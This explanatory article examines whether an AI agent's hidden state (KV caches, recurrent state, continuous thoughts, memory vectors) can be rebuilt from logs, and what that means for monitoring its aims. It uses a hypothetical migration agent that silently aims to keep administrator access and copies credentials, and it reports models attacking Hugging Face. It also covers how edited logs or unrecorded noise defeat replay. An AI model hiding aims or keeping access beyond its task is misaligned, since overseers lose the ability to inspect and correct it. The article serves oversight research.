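# Hidden state rebuilt from logged text and hidden state a model generates for itself: which makes an AI agent's aims harder to inspect

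## What does a language model carry from one step to the next?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in the text so far, computes which pieces of text could plausibly come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run a command, open a file or send a message, and it receives the results as more text. A job that takes an agent hours or days consists of many thousands of these steps, and the agent has to carry information from one to the next. Some of that information is text, which people can read. The rest is hidden state, which consists of vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes at one step and uses at a later one.

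Current reasoning models write out their thinking, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and developers rely heavily on this text to learn what an agent is doing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. When several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened, according to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*). Hidden state gives an overseer no such text, and how far it could let an aim go unnoticed depends first on how a model moves information from step to step.

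### One step of a transformer

Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the transformer. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of thousands of numbers that the model learned for that token during training. After that, it works only with numbers. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes such networks as, in effect, complicated mathematical functions that turn one sequence of numbers into another in a "latent space".

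The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a lay explanation from Astral Codex Ten, puts the number of layers in today's frontier models at probably around 100. At each token's position, the attention part of a layer gathers information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the result using knowledge stored in the model's weights. The vector for a word starts as something like a dictionary entry and becomes more specific to the surrounding sentence with each layer. The technical literature calls each of these intermediate vectors a hidden state, and the ones that matter for an agent are those kept after the step ends.

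For attention, each layer computes three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to add up the values. A key works roughly like a label, and a value like the contents behind it. Both are computed from the output of the layer directly below. Layer 40 at the current token can therefore read what layer 39 produced at every earlier token, but nothing that layer 40 or any higher layer produced there. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from this that information travels at most L steps in one pass through a model with L layers.

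After the top layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) and appends it to the text. At the next step, that token's embedding enters the bottom layer.

The model discards most of this work after each step, including the probabilities of the tokens it did not pick, the top vector, and the intermediate results inside the feed-forward parts. It keeps the keys and values of every layer in a store called the KV cache, because later tokens will need them and recomputing them each time would be wasteful. Only the sampled token goes back to the bottom layer.

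Keys and values can carry far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, since log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) gives the size of the keys and values as 136 kilobytes per token, or more than a million bits, for Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google. Yet only the token carries information from later layers to earlier ones, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

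Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) illustrate this limitation in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* with an example: Fred takes the day off work, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Drawing on experiments by Lepori and colleagues with the model Gemma2-9B, they describe how the shallow layers mix the two senses of "bank", while the deep layers represent it as a river bank. When the model processes the next words, its shallow layers have no access to what the deep layers worked out, so the model may answer a later question about a cash machine as if Fred had gone to a financial bank. If the model had written "the river bank" in its own text, every layer could have used that information from then on. Chain-of-thought reasoning deliberately uses text this way, with the model writing an intermediate result in words that the next step processes from the first layer.

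A log of a run holds the prompts, the tool results and every token the model emitted, including reasoning text that users never see. When engineers say that a model computes a state from "logged inputs", they include the model's own output, because each emitted token became an input one step later. The prompts and tool results alone would not be enough to rebuild the state, since sampling is random and the same prompt can lead to quite different runs.

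### Four carriers

Every ordinary transformer has a KV cache. It grows with each token, and an entry does not change once the model has written it. Replay means regenerating the cache by running the same model over the logged text again, which anyone with the log and the model can do, at least in principle.

Recurrent state does a similar job in models that have state-space layers or other recurrent layers. Such a layer keeps a fixed-size block of numbers and updates it at every token, so new information has to share the space with old information or displace it. The state passes from one token to the next within the same layer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) discusses at some length Kimi-K3, an open model with recurrent layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet.

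A continuous thought is a vector that the model feeds back to itself as its next input in place of a word. In COCONUT, a design from researchers at Meta, the model skips sampling and passes the vector from its top layer directly to its bottom layer. It can repeat this many times before it writes another word, each time passing back a full vector instead of 17 bits.

A memory vector is a vector that a model stores and that is read again in a later step, in a later session or by another agent. Agents can also keep notes as text, which are logged like any other output. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) consider instead a "black box" memory of activation vectors that persists across separate queries. The model can read from this memory, process what it reads, and write the result back for later queries.

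### A migration that takes two days

Suppose a company gives an agent two days to move its software to new servers, with administrator access for the length of the job. The instructions contain one firm prohibition, against touching the billing database. During the first afternoon, the agent may also develop an aim that nobody gave it and that it never writes down, such as keeping this access after the migration ends. A carried aim is an objective or plan that persists across the steps of a run and shapes later actions, wherever the system stores it. The prohibition counts as a carried aim too. The overseer wants the agent to still be carrying the prohibition on day two, without ever carrying the aim of keeping its access.

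The prohibition starts as text in the prompt. Over two days, the text will probably grow longer than the model can read at once, and agents typically handle this by replacing older text with a summary. A careless summary could drop the sentence about billing, though a reader of the log could at least see that it was missing. The two aims could take the following forms in the four carriers.

| Carrier | The prohibition on billing | The unstated aim to keep access |
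|---|---|---|
| KV cache | Keys and values at the words of the instruction, which later tokens can attend to | Keys and values at ordinary words, such as a line of tool output that lists the agent's credentials |
| Recurrent state | A trace in the fixed-size state, which two days of tool output may wear down | A trace in the same state, tied to no particular word |
| Continuous thought | A constraint on a plan that the agent works out between two written words | A step in that plan, which the agent revises from thought to thought without naming it |
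| Memory vector | Part of what the agent stores on the first evening, if the stored vector preserves it | Part of the same vector, still at work on day two when the first day's text has left the context |

The table lists places where an aim could be stored, but doesn't show where aims are stored in real systems. The unstated aim might not be stored in any of these places. A model whose training inclined it towards keeping its access could form the same aim again at every step from its weights and the text it is given.

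An ordinary transformer also may not hold an unwritten choice very firmly. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses only with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. No number fits all three answers. They acknowledge that developers may have trained other models to avoid this failure. Still, the example assumes that a hidden aim stays stable for two days, and some carriers would support that better than others.

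### A loose word and a common claim

Much of the public discussion of hidden state uses the word "neuralese", but people mean different things by it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) uses it for feeding activations directly back into earlier layers, which is what happens with a continuous thought. The post *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* defines it as reasoning of arbitrary depth in latent space, which recurrence makes possible. It gives a fixed definition because researchers had been misunderstanding each other: some had long chains of vectors in mind, while others were thinking of an alien language made up of tokens. The log would contain all of such a language, but nobody would understand it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* uses the word for an unintelligible language in which AI systems communicate with one another.

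The differences began to matter in September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, uses a looped transformer. In a looped transformer, the vectors pass through the same block of layers several times within one step. Kahn applies "neuralese" to the output of that block. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, uses the word more broadly, for reasoning that models do "in their heads" in a form humans cannot reliably follow. Hashim also reports OpenAI's position that Astra is not a neuralese model. Astral Codex Ten reserves "neuralese recurrence" for a finished thought that goes back to the first layer as a vector, and treats a limited loop as no worse for safety than having more layers. This kind of loop lengthens the computation within a single step but does not by itself add another way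 to carry information between steps. Under any of these definitions, one still has to ask which vectors persist and where they go.

One common way to sort the four carriers is by where their vectors come from. On this view, state that a model computes from the log, such as a KV cache or a recurrent state, is safe because anyone who has the log and the model can recompute it. The danger is then in state that a model generates for itself, such as a continuous thought or a memory vector, because it leaves no record. Each half of this view has some support. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* calls the KV cache "entirely redundant" and reports that its method recomputes keys and values bit for bit. Korbak and colleagues warn that models that reason in continuous vectors might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

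The claim nevertheless combines three separate questions. Suppose that on the third day the company finds that its migration agent has kept a copy of the administrator credentials. The first question is whether an investigator can rebuild the hidden state the agent was in when it made the copy. The answer depends on the records and on whether the computation repeats exactly.

At 136 kilobytes per token, the cached state for 100,000 tokens comes to about 13.6 gigabytes of numbers. An inspector could have all these numbers without knowing that some of them encode an intention to keep access.

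Researchers have begun to measure how much reasoning can pass through the state before the agent has to write something people can understand. They call this limit opaque serial depth. The text could leave out both a passing inclination to copy a file and a detailed plan for getting it past the auditors, but the plan presumably takes far more computation.

Even for an ordinary transformer, whether hidden thinking can be rebuilt from the log, whether it can be read, and whether it allows long reasoning are separate questions. A commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* observes that inscrutable thinking in the activations can span an entire written chain of thought as long as it stays shallow, because it can gain depth only by looping through the text. An investigator might be able to rebuild all of that thinking from the log and still be unable to read it, although the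 agent could not have done much long reasoning there. The definitions of continuous thoughts and memory vectors don't guarantee the opposite answer to all three questions.

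## Can a cache or a recurrent state be rebuilt from the log?

Both a cache and a recurrent state can in principle be rebuilt from the log, because each comes from a fixed calculation on tokens that the log holds. In practice, a log can leave out something the calculation needs, and two computers can round the same sum differently.

### Keys and values

Researchers call the vectors that pass from layer to layer in a transformer the residual stream, because each layer adds its own result to the vector it receives and passes the sum upwards. If h is the vector that enters a layer at position p, the layer computes the key k and the value v there as

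k = Rₚ Wₖ n(h)

v = Wᵥ n(h)

Here n(h) is h rescaled to a standard size, and Wₖ and Wᵥ are grids of weights that stay the same after training. Rₚ rotates the key by angles that depend only on p, so the key also encodes its token's position in the text. Nothing in either formula is random. At the bottom layer, h is the token's embedding, which comes from a lookup table. Each layer uses its keys and values to compute the vectors from which the next layer computes its own keys and values, so the tokens determine the whole cache.

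Kaleem Ullah Qasim and colleagues at Southwest Jiaotong University formally prove this in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. Their proof is that the original run and the reconstruction apply the same operations to the same h in the same order, so the difference between them is zero. Qasim and colleagues acknowledge that this was already implicit in the definition of a transformer, but argue that nobody had systematically examined its practical consequences.

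They then tested it on six open models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. They ran each model on a short prompt, saved the cache and the vectors entering each layer, and recomputed every key and value from those vectors. In the five models that use ordinary attention throughout, every recomputed number matched the cache exactly. In another test, each model wrote 30 tokens twice, once with a cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step. All six models produced the same tokens both ways, so the cache adds no information of its own, but working without it took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

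The sixth model, Gemma 3-4B, was a partial exception. In 29 of its 34 layers, a token can attend only to a recent stretch of text, called a sliding window. The recomputed values in those layers were exact, but the keys were wrong because the formula used the token's position in the whole text, while the model used its position in the window. When Qasim and colleagues ran Gemma on keys recomputed this way, its score on a common-sense test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. In a 30-token test, processing the text from scratch with Gemma's own code still produced the right tokens. The error therefore came from the recomputation formula, but it shows that a replay has to handle positions and windows exactly as the original model did.

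Qasim and colleagues propose storing one residual vector per token and recomputing the keys and values from it when the model needs them. Their figure of 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma's cache comes from 34 layers × 4 sets of keys and values per layer × 256 numbers in each key or value × 2 for keys and values × 2 bytes per number. A single residual vector has 2,560 numbers and takes 5 kilobytes. But the formulas above use a different h at each layer, so the model has to run the layers again to produce the other vectors from the stored one. Storing all 34 would take 170 kilobytes per token, which is more than the cache itself.

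If the model is going to rerun its layers anyway, an investigator can start from the tokens. For a run of 100,000 tokens, Gemma's cache takes 13.6 gigabytes, storing one vector per token would take about 0.5 gigabytes, and the tokens themselves take about 0.2 megabytes. *KVzap* (2026), an Nvidia paper on shrinking caches, gives a much larger cache size of 335 gigabytes for an older model with 65 billion parameters at 128,000 tokens. A company is unlikely to archive many caches of that size, so keeping the text is more realistic.

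### Recurrent state

In a recurrent layer, the thing to rebuild is the fixed-size state and not a growing cache. For state-space layers, the most widely studied type, Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the update as

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

In this formula, h is the recurrent state, and xₜ is the layer's input at token t. Aₜ sets how much of the old state is kept, and Bₜ sets how the new input is added. In earlier designs, A and B were the same at every token. In *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023), the layer computes them from the current input, so the state can keep information from a relevant token and leave out a filler word. The state is no harder to rebuild, because the layers below compute that input from the logged tokens, so the log determines A and B too.

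Putting each state into the formula for the next one turns the recurrence into a sum over the inputs. If the state starts at zero, then after three tokens it is

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Each input is multiplied by its own B and then by every later A. *Arcee* (2025), a paper on generating images with Mamba layers, gives the same sum for any number of steps.

This is easy to check when the state is a single number. Let A always be 0.5 and B always be 1, and let the inputs be 1, 0 and 1. The state starts at 0 and becomes 1, then 0.5, then 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.25. The sum also gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.

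The final state alone doesn't reveal what the model read, because inputs of 5, 0 and 0 would also end at 1.25. Rebuilding the state also requires a log that goes back to the beginning. Without the first input, the example would end at 1 instead of 1.25. Old information fades by half at every step in this example, but a layer that sets A close to 1 can keep it for a very long time. Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model to recall items from sequences of 256 tokens, and it still did so perfectly in sequences of about a million. An investigator who replays only the second day of the server migration could therefore miss something the agent has carried since the first day.

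Mamba can also process a text in parallel and reach the same state. It treats each stretch of text as a pair (A, b), which means "multiply the incoming state by A and add b". *MambaByte* (2024), which applies Mamba to raw bytes, gives the rule for joining two stretches. When (A₂, b₂) follows (A₁, b₁), the combined pair is (A₂A₁, A₂b₁ + b₂).

In the example, the three tokens are (0.5, 1), (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1). Joining the last two first gives (0.25, 1). Joining the first token to that gives (0.125, 1.25), and applying this pair to a starting state of 0 again gives 1.25. The tokens must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so a chip can join many pairs at once and then join the results. This method is called a parallel scan, and *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) works through a similar example with four steps. *ScanWeaver* (2026) describes the calculation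 as sequential "only in its naive formulation". This also matters for how much step-by-step reasoning such a layer can do.

Mamba uses both methods. During training the whole text is available, so the layer scans it in parallel, but when generating text it has to update the state one token at a time. To save memory during training, Gu and Dao recompute the intermediate states when needed instead of storing them. An investigator with a complete log also has the whole text and can run the parallel version.

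### What a replay needs

To find out what state the migration agent was in just before it copied the administrator credentials, the company's engineers would load the model and give it everything in the agent's context at that moment as one long input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses this procedure to check whether a company that sells access to a model is running the model it advertises. A model can process existing text much faster than it can write new text, often with three to five times the throughput.

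A replay of this kind doesn't need the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. The seed affected only which tokens the model picked in the original run, and the log already lists those tokens. The replay does need the following.

| What the replay needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact weights of the model version that ran | The replay produces another model's state on the same text |
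| The tokenizer, or the token numbers themselves | The same text may split into different tokens, which changes the embeddings and shifts the positions |
| The system prompt and any other hidden instructions | Every later vector lacks the influence of that text |
| Every sampled token, including hidden reasoning | The model has to sample again and may take a different path |
| Tool results exactly as the agent received them | Calling the tool again may return something else, especially after the servers have moved |
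| Images and other files that the agent was shown | A caption or file name does not give the model the same input |
| The rules for shortening the context and for evicting or compressing the cache | The model attends to material that the agent no longer had, or had only in a rougher form |

The last row is easy to overlook because a log can contain every word without recording which words the agent had available at a given step. Many systems evict cache entries to save memory. The model then computes the keys and values for every later token without access to those entries, so a replay that keeps them would produce a state the agent never had.

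Qasim and colleagues tested five common eviction methods on two small models. Even when the methods kept 384 of 512 tokens, the text that followed matched the full-cache version in only 6% to 28% of tokens. This probably overstates the problem for a replay, because the log fixes the tokens, whereas when a model writes freely, one different token changes the text that follows. The result still shows that eviction changes the computation.

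Compressing the cache also affects the output. Karvonen and colleagues had a server store its cache in 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. They could reliably detect the change from the output text alone after roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An investigator who doesn't know about such a setting would rebuild a slightly different cache.

A replay produces the state that the model would have on a given text, whether or not the model wrote that text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, and submit internal states that match perfectly. They call such a match proof of "reconstructability" rather than of "generation authenticity". A checker who has the seed can also test whether the model would have picked those tokens. If someone had edited the migration log to remove a suspicious line of reasoning, the company could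 rebuild a state from the edited log without any error, but it would not be the state the model had during the migration.

### Why the same model gives different numbers

The proof that a cache can be recomputed exactly assumes that the computer performs its operations in the same order each time. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the total depend on the order of additions. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that summing the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

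A key, a value or an attention result comes from sums with hundreds or thousands of terms. GPUs, the chips that run most large models, split these sums into pieces and work on the pieces at the same time. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the routines a language model uses to process text almost never depend on which piece finishes first, and that they give the same bits every time they receive exactly the same work. So the differences don't usually come from the chip adding the pieces in whatever order they finish, although people often blame this. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes dependence on finishing order as uncommon in current language models.

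The order in which a server adds the numbers for a request can depend on how many other people are using it. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and its software decides how to split each sum partly by the size of the batch. *God Does Not Play Dice* gives the example of an attention routine in which the batch size determines how many pieces the cache is divided into.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model always took the most probable token, which removed randomness from sampling, but it still produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". A rounding difference had changed which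 of two almost equally probable tokens ranked first, and the answers diverged from there. Fixing the seed would not have prevented this, because a seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

A replay also processes the whole text together, whereas the original agent wrote its tokens one at a time and read the earlier keys and values from its cache. Unless the attention software is designed to prevent it, the sum for the 1,000th token may be split differently when 999 earlier tokens are already in the cache than when none are. Mamba's two methods have the same problem, because grouping the pairs differently doesn't matter in exact arithmetic but can change the rounding. An investigator could therefore get slightly different numbers even on the same machine with nobody else using it.

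Batch-invariant software can prevent this by always splitting the sums in the same way, whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, though in a separate speed test the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have both adopted the approach, but that a single request needing exact results could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%. In the paper's assessment, operators at the start of 2026 used deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification, not for serving real users.

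The overhead of exact replay may be shrinking. *CoRun* (2026) uses ordinary fast routines for most operations and pads every batch to a standard shape, because most of those routines give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *Vosti* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that batch size, request scheduling and the amount of text already in the cache cannot change a single bit of the model's output scores. That guarantee covers a fixed model on a fixed configuration, so a company loses it by replaying its log on newer chips. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that the same model with the same input and seed can give different results on different GPUs. It reproduces the arithmetic of a particular GPU so that an auditor can check the original result.

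For runs on ordinary servers, the alternative is to record more about the conditions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) lists the batch composition, the versions of the low-level routines and how the operator divided the model among chips. It reports that many fast systems are already bit-for-bit reproducible when the hardware, routines and batch size stay the same. But an agent that works for two days goes through a very large number of batches, and few operators are likely to have recorded each one.

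### How close a replay comes

Without that record, a replay gives an approximation. Karvonen and colleagues tested how close it is on three open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They generated about a million tokens in each of several setups, which differed in their GPUs and in how the work was divided among them, and then ran the logged text through a reference copy of the model. Given the same seed, the reference copy produced the same token as the original more than 98% of the time. When the tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible candidates.

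Matching tokens could hide larger differences in the vectors, so they compared those too. Because storing every vector would take too much space, they used a random projection, which compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between vectors. The ordinary differences between honest runs were small. When they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, the vectors changed enough that they could recognise the altered model almost perfectly after two tokens. Storing the cache in 8-bit numbers is a subtler change, which took about four tokens to detect in Llama 3.1 8B.

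These comparisons suggest that a careful replay usually reproduces the original state more closely than a mildly compressed cache does. Mild compression changes a model's behaviour only slightly, since models altered this slightly often still picked the same token more than 95% of the time. An intention that keeps influencing an agent for two days presumably doesn't depend on the last digits of the numbers that encode it.

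The results were less reassuring for the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts. On a busy server, the choice of parts can depend on other people's requests, so a replay might send a token through different parts. Karvonen and colleagues needed up to 16 to 20 tokens to detect the compressed cache in this model, because honest runs already differed more from one another. Running it with a different software package changed its token choices about as much as compressing the cache did. Many of today's large models use this design, so the figures for the smaller models may be too optimistic for a frontier agent.

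These tests also covered only transformers and outputs of at most 512 tokens, while the agent in the migration example works for days. In a replay, a small error at least can't grow the way it did in the Feynman answers, because the model reads the next token from the log instead of picking its own. Errors can still build up inside a recurrent state. In the one-number example, an error halves at every step and soon disappears, but a layer with A close to 1, which preserves old instructions, also preserves old rounding errors.

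Even a perfect replay would give the company only numbers that nobody has interpreted. Another experiment by Qasim and colleagues shows that a person can transfer a state while understanding very little of it. They ran a small model on two questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about the language spoken in France. Partway through the question about France, they replaced the model's vectors with those from the question about Australia, and the model answered "Canberra". This happened whichever layer they chose for the swap, because from that point on the model was processing the question about Australia. They didn't need to know which numbers stood for Australia. Similarly, the company could restore its agent to the state it was in just before it copied the credentials and let it continue, without being able to tell from the numbers whether the agent meant to keep the credentials.

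## Can continuous thoughts be rebuilt as well?

An agent's continuous thoughts are vectors that the log doesn't contain. Anyone with the model can still recompute them exactly if the log holds every input to the calculation and the calculation has no random step.

### How Coconut produces a thought

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A special marker right after the question switches the model from writing tokens to feeding its top-layer vectors back as inputs. After a second marker, the model writes the rest of its reasoning or its answer in words.

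If F stands for the whole stack of layers and x for the question with its marker, the thoughts are

z₁ = F(x)

z₂ = F(x, z₁)

z₃ = F(x, z₁, z₂)

and so on. Coconut leaves out sampling, which is the only random part of an ordinary step. The question and the weights therefore determine the first thought, and together with the first thought they determine the second. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models of this kind with up to 8 billion parameters and likewise describe the thoughts as filled in "deterministically".

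In a toy model, each thought is a single number, and the model turns each number z into tanh(2z), which always lies between −1 and 1. If the question sets the starting number at 0.3, the first thought is tanh(0.6), or about 0.537, and the second is tanh(1.074), or about 0.791. The model answers "yes" because the second thought is positive. The log contains the question and the word "yes" but neither thought. Anyone who starts at 0.3 and applies the formula twice will get both.

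So continuous thoughts can be rebuilt in Coconut as Hao and colleagues designed it, contrary to the common claim. Replaying them even requires less logged information than replaying written reasoning, because written reasoning depends on thousands of random draws that the log has to include.

The replay is slower, though, because each thought needs the one before it. If the migration agent had used continuous thoughts between its tool calls, the engineers couldn't process the whole run in one pass. They would give the model the logged text up to the first marker, let it produce its thoughts one after another, give it the next stretch of text, and repeat this until the point where it copied the credentials. Hao and colleagues had the same difficulty in training, where n thoughts take n + 1 passes through the model.

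Their training starts from examples with written reasoning. At each stage, they replace one more written step, starting from the beginning, with one or more thoughts. They score the model only on the remaining text, so it learns to produce thoughts that help it predict that text. The training doesn't require a thought to preserve the sentence it replaced, so a replay recovers the vector but not a hidden sentence.

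### Step counts and lost weights

An investigator also has to know how many thoughts the model had. In the toy example, stopping one step early gives 0.537 instead of 0.791. Hao and colleagues tried two ways of deciding when to stop, which worked about equally well. One used the same number of thoughts every time, which an investigator could look up in the settings. The other trained a small classifier that classifies each thought as a point to continue or stop. A replay can run the classifier again, although a rounding difference could change a close decision. An operator might also vary the number of thoughts for other reasons, such as server load, and the investigator would then have to guess the number unless the log recorded it.

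It may be hard to tell whether such a guess was right. An investigator could check whether the model, given the rebuilt thoughts, goes on to favour the logged text, but a model whose output depends little on its thoughts could pass this check with the wrong ones. When Chang and colleagues removed every latent vector from their model, only 10.7% of its answers changed. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to play chess with continuous thoughts, and found that it played about as well when those thoughts were replaced with random noise of the same size or with one fixed vector.

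Losing a model's weights does more harm when the model reasons in continuous thoughts than when it reasons in text. If a company deletes an old version of an ordinary model, nobody can rebuild its cache, but the chain of thought can still be read in the log. With a deleted Coconut model, the log still has the question and the answer, but the reasoning between them can't be recovered. Companies replace their models often, so this is probably the most likely way for continuous thoughts to be lost.

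### Soft tokens and deliberate noise

A milder way to avoid choosing a word is to mix several. A method called Soft Thinking averages the embeddings of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average back. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, the next input is

0.7 × e(left) + 0.3 × e(right)

where e is a token's embedding. The result is called a soft token. No draw takes place here either, so a replay can recompute the probabilities and then the mixture. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) calls the method "inherently deterministic" and treats this as a weakness, because a model that always thinks the same thing about a question can't try out alternatives.

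Trying alternatives matters for reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt a problem many times and strengthen whatever led to good answers. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, supply the missing variety by adding random noise to every soft token:

input = Σ pᵢeᵢ + σε

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, eᵢ is its embedding, ε is a vector of random numbers, and σ sets their size. They set σ to 0.33 times the typical size of a token embedding, so the noise is far larger than any rounding error. With this noise, they trained models of up to 8 billion parameters to reason through hundreds of soft tokens, compared with about six continuous thoughts under earlier training methods.

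A replay of ordinary text doesn't need the random seed, because the log already contains the sampled text. The log doesn't contain the noise used to generate continuous thoughts. If the operator kept the seed, the investigator can regenerate that noise, provided that the software draws its random numbers in the same order. Without the seed, a replay produces a chain of thoughts the model could have produced, and the investigator can't tell how it differs from the real one.

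Soft-token methods often mix only the 10 to 30 most probable tokens, so an operator could log a noise-free mixture as a short list of tokens and weights. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) shows that after random noise of this sort is added, the vector almost certainly no longer matches any such mixture. To log a noisy soft token, the operator would have to store the seed or the vector itself.

How much this matters depends on whether anyone uses the noise outside training. Butt and colleagues got their best results by training with noisy soft tokens and then having the trained model write ordinary tokens, which would leave an ordinary log. But they also cite Wu and colleagues, who could confirm the benefits claimed for Soft Thinking only when they added noise while the model was answering. Developers who want a soft-token model to perform well may therefore have a reason to add noise, even though it makes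 the model's thoughts unrecoverable.

### When rounding errors grow

Even without deliberate noise, rounding can make a replay differ from the original run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that this affects outputs far more in the 16-bit format BF16 than in 32-bit numbers. In BF16, the next number after 1 is 1.0078 (*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, 2026), so rounding can shift a number just above 1 by up to about 0.0039.

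Each further thought may enlarge or shrink such an error. Suppose each thought multiplies it by 1.1. After 100 thoughts, it would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as large, turning 0.0039 into 54. Real vectors don't get that large, so in practice the error would grow until the replayed thought had little to do with the original, which would take about 58 thoughts at this rate. Computing in 64-bit numbers, with a starting error of about 10⁻¹⁶, would delay this until about the 385th thought. If each thought instead halves the error, 0.0039 falls to 0.000015 after eight thoughts and is effectively zero long before the hundredth.

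Every thought also adds a rounding error of its own. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, give a formula for the average squared error after M thoughts:

E = dσ² × (1 − L²ᴹ) / (1 − L²)

The vector has d numbers, σ is the size of the fresh error in each, and L is the factor by which a thought multiplies an existing error. With L at 1.1, the typical error after 100 thoughts is about 30,000 times the error from a single thought. With L at 0.5, the typical error levels off at about 1.15 times the single-thought error. Zou and colleagues correctly emphasise that errors accumulate even in a stable chain, but their formula also caps the total whenever L is below 1. They define L as the most a thought can stretch any difference, so the formula is better read as an upper limit than as a prediction.

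The toy model can do both. Starting at 0.301 instead of 0.3 changes the first thought by 0.0014, the second by 0.0011 and the third by only 0.0003, and after more steps the two chains are practically identical. But a replay is least reliable near zero, the boundary between the two answers, because the formula roughly doubles any difference there. Chains that start at 0.001 and −0.001 move apart until the first settles at about 0.96, which gives the answer "yes", and the second at about −0.96, which gives "no".

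In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) repeatedly fed real language models the average of their own next-token embeddings, as in Soft Thinking. Depending on the settings, the models either fell into a repeating loop or behaved chaotically, with small differences growing from step to step. In the smallest model, Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops twice, changing only how the computer grouped the requests into batches. The text changed in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the repeating ones, even though the calculation used 64-bit numbers.

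This is the most direct evidence that rounding can ruin a replay of continuous thoughts, but the set-up was artificial. The prompt stayed fixed, the model saw only its latest soft token instead of a growing chain, and Jones steered it towards certain topics by adding a vector to its residual stream. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent doing real work would become chaotic.

Chang and colleagues are more reassuring about Coconut-style chains, which they describe as a "contractive descent" towards the answer. Their evidence is a score that falls at every step in 99% of chains. However, they trained the score to fall along these chains, and a falling score doesn't show that two slightly different chains move closer together. A better reason not to worry about today's Coconut models is that their chains are short. If each thought enlarged an error by a factor of 1.1, the error would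 grow by less than 80% over six thoughts, though it would grow far more over hundreds.

### Why written tokens keep a replay on course

When ordinary text is replayed, rounding errors can spread from one position to later ones through attention, but they move up a layer each time, so the number of layers limits how many times they can spread. In a chain of continuous thoughts, any error that reaches the top layer is fed back into the bottom layer with the thought and passes through every layer again.

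Zou and colleagues describe a related benefit during generation. Choosing a token discards any error too small to change the choice, so the next step starts from an embedding without that error. This protection fails when two tokens are almost equally probable, as in the Feynman answers. A replay avoids that problem because it reads its tokens from the log.

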